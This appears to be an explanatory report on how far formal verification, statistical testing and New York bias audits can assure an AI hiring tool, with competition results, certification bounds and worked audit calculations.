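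Some of the benchmarks test monotonicity, a property similar to the rule that more relevant experience should never lower an applicant's score. α,β-CROWN proved all the problems in NN4Sys, which includes monotonicity properties. In the competition's extended track, it found counterexamples for all 50 monotonicity problems on the aircraft networks. A provider that trains a hiring tool without enforcing such a rule should probably expect the tool to break it for some inputs.

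Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 regular-track problems. It had no penalised answers, unlike several longer-established verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

### How far to trust a "proved" verdict

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the regular track that the organisers penalised.

| Tool | Problems decided | Penalised answers |
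|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

These counts mix false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or did not work. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The table can also miss false proofs, because the organisers penalise one only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

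ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 of the ViT problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. ACT received full marks, and its result may be a real advance. But the benchmark's proposers had removed most problems that have counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. If some of ACT's proofs are wrong, the competition had little chance of catching them.

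SobolBox got points for results that its own developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". It tests properties rather than proving them: it samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs it can find, and reports a property as proved if these stay within the permitted range. It gave this result for 204 properties, and only two of its answers drew a penalty.

Rerunning a hiring tool's proof with a second verifier gives less assurance if the two verifiers share code. SuperSimple, for instance, computes its bounds with a library from the α,β-CROWN team, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

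The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof with every "proved" verdict. The assessor would then rely on the checking program, which can be much simpler than the verifier, so it would matter less that an AI wrote most of the verifier's code.

### What provability costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Kaulen measured it on six networks trained to be easy to verify, using two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to two steps.

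| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

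Training for robustness over a larger radius lowers accuracy. The normal network trained for 8/255 gets 57% of the CIFAR-10 images right, against 84% for the one trained for 2/255, and its robustness has been proved for barely a third of the images. Most people would still hardly notice a change of eight steps out of 255.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, which makes some comparisons uncertain. At 2/255, for example, the results don't show whether the wide or the normal network is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all of its timed-out images were provably robust, its figure would rise to 74.6%, while the normal network's could reach at most 72.6%.

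The provider of the hiring tool could face a similar trade-off. Training the network so that small changes to an application provably don't matter may also make it worse at telling good applicants from poor ones.

### Networks that control machines

Most VNN-COMP problems concern a single run of a network. When a network steers a vehicle, its output changes the vehicle's position, which changes the network's next input, and a proof has to cover many steps of this loop. The ARCH competition has a category for such systems. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the participants describe it as a "friendly competition" in which four tools tackled 12 benchmarks. The field is much smaller than VNN-COMP's, partly because errors in the bounds can build up from step to step.

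*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) adapts an example that shows how a verifier's bounds can grow while the true region shrinks. At each step, a point on a plane turns 45 degrees around the origin and its distance from the origin is multiplied by 0.85. The point spirals inwards, and after ten steps it is about a fifth as far from the origin as it was at the start. The verifier is given only a square with upright sides that contains the starting point, and it has to use an upright square at every step. After one step the true region is a smaller, tilted square, but an upright square that contains it has to be 1.2 times as wide as the original. After ten steps the verifier's square is about six times as wide as the original. Tools such as CORA reduce the problem by using zonotopes, which can turn with the system.

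### Language models

Nobody has yet proved a useful property of a whole frontier language model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study of how language models respond to altered inputs, finds that the main exact and approximate verification methods still work only on small networks. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

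Much of the recent work uses GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of that version. Attention is how the model combines information from different words. The experiments cover five text samples.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyzed all of GPT-2's layers but proved a different kind of property. Researchers who want to interpret a language model often train a simpler substitute for part of a layer, whose units they can label with concepts. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the substitute's output can differ from the original's when someone replaces words with synonyms. In later layers the limits were looser, and Ladner and Althoff considered them too loose for meaningful interpretation. Training the substitute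 with verification in mind cut the proved limit by about 90% in the layer they tested.

Verifiers can't yet carry a set of inputs through the whole of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new set at each layer from the values that altered sentences produce there. The proofs for individual layers therefore don't combine into a proof about the model's answer. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Better verifiers could not prove robustness in those cases, because the property is false.

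Other researchers choose easier models or narrower questions. Xie and Alanwar work with small models that read a text word by word and keep a fixed-size memory, and they can certify a document's label however long the altered text before it is. According to *Veriphi* (2026), BEAVER explores the texts that a language model can generate and checks them against a constraint. Once a text breaks the constraint, no continuation can be allowed to repair it, as with a ban on a certain word, so the search can abandon a text at the first violation. Developers of the verifier NeuralSAT have proposed ZonoGPT (2026), a method of enclosing sets of values, intended for large GPT models.

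Memory is another obstacle, because standard tools keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods for training large models so that several processors can share the work. This should allow larger networks, but it does not tighten loose bounds.

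Suppose the hiring tool used a language model to turn each CV into numbers and a small network to score them. The provider could realistically prove properties of the small network, but the proof would not cover how a change in the CV's wording affects the numbers the language model produces.

### The specification gap

Nobody can write "this image shows a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values, or write a complete formula for "this tool treats applicants fairly". Researchers therefore prove substitute properties. For images, the property is usually local robustness, which means that small changes to a picture people have already labelled don't change how the system classifies it. A proof about 1,000 labelled pictures of pedestrians covers only those pictures and small changes to them.

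The range a proof covers can be tiny. In MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots, the property is that the network still recognises an object after the camera moves by something on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a robot moves much further than these distances every time it takes a picture.

safeNLP shows how a stand-in can mislead in both directions. One of its aims is to guarantee that a chatbot recognises when a user asks whether it is human. Its proposers generated paraphrases of such questions, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The property is that a small network gives every point in the box the right class. A user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof says nothing. A counterexample,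 on the other hand, might be a point inside the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence. The 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found are therefore not 662 questions that would fool a chatbot.

The name of a fairness property can suggest far more than its formula contains. *Language Models That Walk the Talk: A Framework for Formal Fairness Certificates* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that small changes to a text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, can alter a model's prediction. Proving that a model lacks this weakness would be worthwhile, but a hiring tool could be completely stable under such changes and still give lower scores to everyone who has taken parental leave.

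More computing power won't close this gap. The provider can only add more properties, and people who know recruitment can check whether those properties capture what matters. A proof is most useful when the requirement is close to a formula, such as "the entry in the sex field must not affect the score".

### The floating-point gap

Most proofs assume that a network calculates with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers round. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so from 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) upwards it can't represent every whole number, and 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the steps:

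(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

A network adds up thousands of products, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order each time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about the ideal model need not hold for the deployed one. Xie and Alanwar state the same limit for their own certificates, which apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to a version deployed in single precision.

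The VNN-COMP organisers faced the problem when judging counterexamples. In 2026 they gave full points to a counterexample whose output missed the required condition by up to 0.0001, but did not let it overturn another tool's proof. They concede that the status of a borderline case may still depend on the software that runs the network.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding errors made robustness certificates false for three ordinarily trained image networks. At the usual radius, a search among ordinary digital images found no certified test image whose certificate was false because of rounding. False certificates existed only at radii of about two millionths or less. The networks were safe because their rounding errors happened to be very small, which the certifier had not checked. Murray also shows that someone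 who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary images at the usual radius. This matters for compliance because the provider who wants the certificate also controls the weights.

Unlike the specification gap, this gap has a technical solution. If the hiring tool's rounding error is provably at most 0.01 points, proving that an applicant's score is at least 70.01 in real arithmetic guarantees that the computed score is at least 70. Murray's certifier applies this idea to simple networks and takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It certifies somewhat fewer inputs than a method that ignores rounding. The mathematics behind it has a computer-checked proof, but the certifying program does not.

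### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system is safe in its surroundings, instead of proving isolated facts about a network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes. The guarantee can be a probability:

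P(the system causes an unacceptable effect, according to the world model) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number chosen in advance.

VNN-COMP contains small examples of this arrangement. In the benchmark LSNC-ReLU, a network controls a small drone with several rotors, and the specification requires the drone to settle into a stable state. To prove this, the verifier checks a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that should keep falling as the drone settles. The world model is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12.

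The drone example also shows the proposal's main difficulty, which is that the proof concerns a learned approximation of the drone's motion and does not establish how far that approximation is from a real drone in a gust of wind. For a hiring tool, the world model would have to describe how applicants write CVs, how recruiters respond to scores and how people would have performed in jobs they were never given. No such model exists, and one reliable enough to base a proof on is unlikely. Someone would also have to define an unacceptable effect on an applicant, which is the specification gap again.

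Supporters can reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious instead of exact. For example, it can allow for any wind up to a certain speed, so that a proof covers every case within that limit. Engineers can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simple backup controller when conditions leave the range that the model covers. This is a good answer for drones, whose physics is well understood and which can often land safely, but it is much weaker for hiring, where nobody would notice that the model had failed and there is no obvious safe state.

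Another objection is scale, since verifiers can't yet handle all of GPT-2, but this objection has a stronger reply. A large AI system could write a small controller or program, together with a proof that the smaller system is safe. Checking a proof is routine even though finding one may take great ingenuity, so a simple checker could examine the proof without anyone having to verify the large system.

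Most progress in 2025 and 2026 has been in the verifier. The α,β-CROWN team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) a method that can more than halve the time needed to verify Lyapunov functions. In 2026, three tools decided all 12 problems in cersyve, a benchmark that requires safety throughout a controller's entire range of states. AI has also begun to do some of the proof work, as the proposal assumes it will. Murray developed the computer-checked theory of rounding with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorems.

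The world models in these examples are still very small. The cersyve tasks use two to six numbers to describe the surroundings, which can be enough for the position and speed of a simple machine.

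## Statistical certificates based on random testing

Formal verifiers can't yet handle a hiring tool that reads CVs with a large language model, but its provider can run it on thousands of randomly chosen applications and count the failures. The provider can use that count to calculate a statistical certificate, an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. The test requires no access to the model's weights, and it also covers the software that extracts dates from a CV, which a proof about the scoring network leaves out.

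Suppose the provider wants to know how often the tool misreads a CV badly enough to put the applicant on the wrong side of the interview cut-off. For each test, a member of staff enters the CV's details by hand and the network scores the application again. The test fails if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the true failure rate. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a run of 299 tests would be clean slightly less than 5% of the time. A provider that sees 299 passes can therefore rule out failure rates of 1% or more, at a 5% risk of being misled. In general, the limit is the value of p that gives a clean run a probability of exactly 5%:

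(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

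| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of tests the provider needs, to about 4,740 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The 95% is how often the method avoids a false limit, not the probability that this particular tool's failure rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on how reliable such tools usually are.

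Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the calculation to eight public test suites for language models. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1 in 100, but none has enough for 1 in 1,000. If a model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a suite of 520 prompts would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful answers. Kaur recommends that developers who see no harmful answers publish the limit (0.57% for 520 prompts) instead of reporting only that they saw none.

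The bound is deliberately cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the objection that the rule of three is pessimistic, and that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. A tool with 2,995 clean tests may well fail far less often than once in 1,000. This seems a tolerable fault for compliance, since a provider that finds the limit too harsh can run more tests.

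### One failure in a billion

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) points out that the accepted limit for some aircraft failures is one in a billion per hour of operation. Showing by testing that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft. A small network could process 3 billion inputs within days, but someone would have to find 3 billion independent, realistic situations and know the right answer to each.

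Safety engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini recall that each kind of evidence they examined, including testing and good engineering practice, ran into limits as requirements became stricter.

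A backup system helps less if the conditions that make the main system fail, such as fog, can also make the backup fail. If a network fails once in 100,000 cases and its backup once in 10,000, the two fail together once in a billion cases only if their failures are independent. Without evidence of independence, the formula in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sets the safe limit on the joint failure rate at the smaller of the two rates, 1 in 100,000.

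Tests designed to provoke failures can give much stronger evidence than random ones. In Kaur's invented example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack would then be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts without a failure would be that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The team would first have to measure its success rate on models known to be unsafe, which developers rarely report doing.

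For safety-critical uses, a regulator shouldn't accept a one-in-a-billion claim based on random tests alone. Random tests can realistically support limits around 1 in 10,000. The remaining assurance has to come from proofs of narrower properties, backups whose independence someone has examined, or restrictions on where the system operates.

### Randomised smoothing

Random tests can also support a claim about a single input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved an earlier method that works as follows:

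1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower limit on the share of all possible noisy copies that would receive this label. The limit holds with a stated confidence.
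4. If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every input closer than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A share p of a normal curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the average. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it applies to all the changes together, unlike the ε used earlier.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the input moves all its noisy copies, and some cross into a region where the classifier gives a different label. The share with the original label falls fastest when that region's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. Even then, a move of distance d leaves a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. That share stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

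Suppose the provider of the hiring tool puts all features on a common scale where one unit is a year of career gap. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64, so changing the gap by up to seven months, deliberately or accidentally, cannot change the answer. However, the guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the provider would have to use the vote in the product and run the network many times for each applicant. The noise would also create impossible applications, such as ones with a negative career gap. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes another weakness, which is that classifiers tend to do badly on noisy copies unless their developers train them for it.

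The zero-failure bound limits the radius even if all the copies receive the same label. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 copies support a radius of only about 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies support about 3.8σ.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image took 110 seconds. They reported a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, enough to change one colour value by half its range, and 19% at a radius of 2.

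Randomized smoothing is still the leading way to certify the robustness of large networks, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), but it was designed for classifiers and does not directly suit systems that write free text. It now also requires less computation at small radii. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report 56% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with 2,000 runs per image. A verification method that needs only one run had reached 35% on a somewhat different network.

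Their own variant cuts the 2,000 runs to 51 but gives a weaker guarantee, which is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an alteration has changed the answer. The guarantee does not cover any particular input or group. If a tenth of the hiring tool's applicants were over 55, the wrong approvals could all be in that group and affect up to half of it.

### A failure limit set by an authority

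None of these calculations determines how high a failure rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority decide this before anyone tests the system. The authority would publish δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input changes that the system must withstand. The developer would use two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, and the system would pass only if that limit was no higher than δ. After a material update, the developer would repeat the test with the same δ and ε. Outside assessors could also run the test, because the tools need only the system's outputs.

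RoMA, developed by Levy and Katz, examines one input at a time. It makes perhaps 1,000 random changes to the input within ε and, for each one, records the highest score the network gives any wrong label. If these scores fit a normal distribution, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong label would score above a chosen threshold. In one example, the threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a failure rate of about 4%. If the scores do not fit, RoMA transforms them mathematically and checks again. If they still do not fit, it returns no result.

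Levy and Katz chose this method because counting rare failures directly takes too many samples. The method assumes that a normal curve also describes cases nobody has observed. Under that curve, a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, whereas the highest of 1,000 samples usually lies a little over three above it. Checking those samples can't establish that the curve still holds at six. Without the curve, 1,000 samples with no failures support an upper limit of only 0.3% on the failure rate.

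The experiments so far don't test rare failures. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact method on six small networks whose true failure rates ranged from about 10% to 95%. RoMA's estimates were all within one percentage point of the true rates. That is impressive at those rates, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl cite the comparison as evidence for RoMA on networks such as those of ACAS Xu, but the exact method ran out of time on all five ACAS Xu problems, so there were no true rates to compare with RoMA's estimates.

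The normal curve often fits poorly before the transformation. In the original experiments on small images, it fitted fewer than 13% of cases at that stage. RoMA completed between 82% and 90% of its checks in those experiments. The normal curve also failed to fit for typing errors in text, although the estimates happened to be within 0.2 points of the exact figures.

gRoMA averages RoMA's results over a sample of inputs from one output category, such as "pedestrian", and adds a margin of error. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images for each of ten categories and found robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%, with a margin of five percentage points. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the measured one by more than t with a probability of at most

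e^(−2nt²).

This bound is valid but loose for small limits, as *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) also notes. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n must be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, whereas the zero-failure bound needs 4.6 billion tests without a failure for the same limit. A derivation in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on object detection with laser sensors, implies that testers need at least that many tests unless they assume something about how failures are distributed.

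Levy and Perl set the permitted risk at one in a billion per hour in their case study of an automatic braking system. They divide this risk among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs, but report no measurements. They acknowledge that random sampling could miss a small but catastrophic region of inputs, and that the certificate does not cover malicious attacks or conditions outside ε. A similar certificate for a hiring tool would not cover applicants who fill their CVs with keywords to raise their scores, because those changes are not random.

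The groups in gRoMA, which the proposal describes as "group-aware", are output categories, such as "above the cut-off" and "below the cut-off" for the hiring tool. A provider could run gRoMA separately on women's and men's applications, but this would measure how often small changes alter the answer for each group, not how often each group gets an interview. Levy and Perl state that their framework does not address fairness.

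The public limit is the more useful half of the proposal, because under the AI Act the provider of the hiring tool chooses its own thresholds. An authority could set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for misread CVs and require 2,995 tests without an error, without relying on a normal curve.

### How a clean run can mislead

Suppose the hiring tool passes all 2,995 tests. The limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the test CVs resemble those in use, the tests are independent, the staff recognise every failure, and nobody has adjusted the tool to the test CVs.

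Kaur shows that a test with no failures places no limit on failures in use unless something links the test inputs to the inputs in use. Kaur also found that prompts in two well-known test suites were about three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' questions. If the provider drew its test CVs from office workers' applications, nearly all of them may be neat PDF files. A warehouse operator might then buy the tool and receive photographs of printed CVs from 5% of its applicants. If the tool misreads a fifth of the photographs badly enough to change the outcome, the failure rate is 1%, ten times the certified limit. The mix of applications can also change after the test, and even a representative sample may contain few members of a small group. If 60 of the 2,995 CVs list foreign qualifications, the limit for such applicants is 4.9%.

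CVs made with the same template are not independent tests, because a tool that reads one correctly will probably read the others correctly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) contains the same warning about invoices from one supplier. Suppose the 2,995 CVs come from 120 templates, with about 25 CVs each. If the template completely determines whether the tool succeeds, the provider has run only 120 independent tests, and the limit is 2.5%. If results for CVs that share a template have a mild correlation of 0.1, a standard approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent tests and a limit of roughly 1 in 300.

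The staff who check the results can also make mistakes. If they notice only 60% of failures, the limit applies only to those failures, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 600. A language model used as the checker might make errors on the same CVs as the tool and miss every failure. The problem is worse when failure means rejecting a suitable applicant, because the tool may have the same biases as the recruiter who checks it.

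Tuning the software on the test data is probably the easiest mistake to make. If the provider finds four misread CVs, fixes the software and reruns the same 2,995 without a failure, the second run shows that the repairs worked on those four, but it doesn't support the limit, which needs fresh CVs. Choosing among versions has a similar effect. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, corrects for picking the best of 315 decision rules on the same data, which raises the number of error-free examples needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 171.

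Even with fresh CVs for each attempt, a provider can repeat the test until its tool passes. A tool that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 cases in a test, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty such tests. Kaur suggests that developers register their tests in advance and that independent bodies keep the test data. For the hiring tool, an independent body could keep a stock of recent CVs secret, reveal only whether the tool passed, and publish the number of attempts.

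## How a bias audit is calculated

A random test of the hiring tool only works if someone can recognise a failure. A bias audit compares groups of applicants with one another, so nobody has to decide who deserved an interview. New York City was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial hiring systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The calculation requires nothing harder than division, but the result depends heavily on which applicants the auditor counts.

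### Which tools and which auditors

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The software must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The law excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters. Screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer can't avoid the audit by leaving the final choice to a person. But the law doesn't cover software that searches a CV bank for people to invite to apply, because they haven't yet applied for a specific job. The job must be based at least part-time at an office in the city, or be a remote job attached to one.

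The law applies only if the employer gives the tool's output enough weight, so, as *Null Compliance* points out, the same software can need an audit at one company and not at another. An employer that based 60% of its decision on an interview and 40% on the hiring tool's score would not need an audit.

The auditor must be independent of the employer and the provider but needs no particular qualification. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors. It also allows the provider to commission the audit, which creates much the same conflict of interest as letting a provider choose its notified body.

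### From applications to a ratio

Suppose the employer has set the hiring tool to pass everyone who scores at least 70 on to an interview. The auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = applicants in the group who pass ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
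|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 22% | 0.73 |

If the tool only supplies scores and leaves the selection to recruiters, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can give a very different result. Among the same 700 applicants, 208 men (52%) and 142 women (47%) might score above the median, for a ratio of 0.91. Women would then look almost level with men, even though there are far fewer of them among the top scorers, whom recruiters interview first. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises New York's audits for relying on metrics that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

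The auditor calculates impact ratios separately for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the fourteen combinations of the two. The ratio for a combined group can be lower than the ratio for either category alone. In an invented example in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have an impact ratio of 0.82 and Asian applicants 0.65, but Asian women have only 0.33.

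The auditor normally has to use historical data, which are records of how the tool assessed real applicants. Several employers can pool their records, but a company that already uses the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it has contributed its own records. When there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which means any other data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined statistical significance or set any requirements for test data, although the published summary must explain where the data came from.

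The auditor can also limit the records to one region or period, but should explain why. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most favourable figures.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit that gives its date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also state when it began using the tool. The summary must stay online until six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer needs a new audit every year.

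### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so readers of an audit tend to look for a ratio of 0.8. That figure comes from the four-fifths rule, a separate federal rule of thumb. Federal agencies have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The rule appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

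The hiring tool's ratio of 0.73 is below the 0.80 threshold. If six more women had passed, their selection rate would have been 24% and the ratio exactly 0.80.

Under federal law, a low ratio was never enough to establish illegal discrimination, because an employer could defend the procedure by showing that it was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Much of the Uniform Guidelines explains how to show this. New York adopted the federal ratio without requiring this justification, so its auditors don't have to examine whether the tool is good at choosing employees.

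The federal government is now abandoning the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted two to one to do so on 8 December, and that Title VII liability for disparate impact remains. TrustList is a little-known site, and NPR's account of that day's meeting doesn't mention the vote.

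New York's calculation doesn't depend on the guidelines, because the city's own rule contains the formulas. But the law requires auditors to use the racial, ethnic and sex categories that employers must report to the EEOC each year on the EEO-1 form. On 8 December the commission voted to end that reporting, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city's rule lists the categories only in its worked examples, so the city may have to amend the law or the rule to remove doubt about which groups an audit must cover.

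### Chance and small groups

The impact ratio doesn't take account of how many people applied. To judge whether the gap between 30% and 22% could be luck, an auditor can compare it with its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. Overall, 186 of the 700 applicants passed, or 26.6%. If men and women really had the same chance of passing, the standard error would be

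√(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/400 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

The gap of 8 points is about 2.4 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the gap is probably real. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.95, so we can't tell from these figures whether the ratio would fall below four-fifths in the long run.

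With more data, a tool can meet the four-fifths rule and still have a gap in pass rates that is clearly not due to chance. If 1,200 of 4,000 men and 720 of 3,000 women pass, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is exactly 0.80, but the gap between the two rates is more than five standard errors.

Small groups have the opposite problem. Suppose two of the ten applicants from a smaller racial group pass. Their selection rate is 20% and the highest group's is 30%, so their impact ratio is 0.67. If one more had passed, it would have been 1.0. Even if the tool gave every group the same 30% chance of passing, two or fewer applicants in a group of ten would pass about 38% of the time.

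A small group whose rate is unusually high by chance can also distort every other group's ratio, because each group's rate is divided by the highest one. In the "culture fit" example, the highest scoring rate is 75%, shared by Hispanic men (12 of 16) and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (3 of 4). JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* warns readers to treat ratios from such small samples with caution.

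New York lets the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary includes the reason and the group's size and selection rate. But a percentage is a poor way to identify groups that are too small to measure. The "culture fit" example has 168 applicants, so a group of four is 2.4% of the data and its ratio must be reported. In a sample of 50,000, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 900, even though its selection rate would be quite precise.

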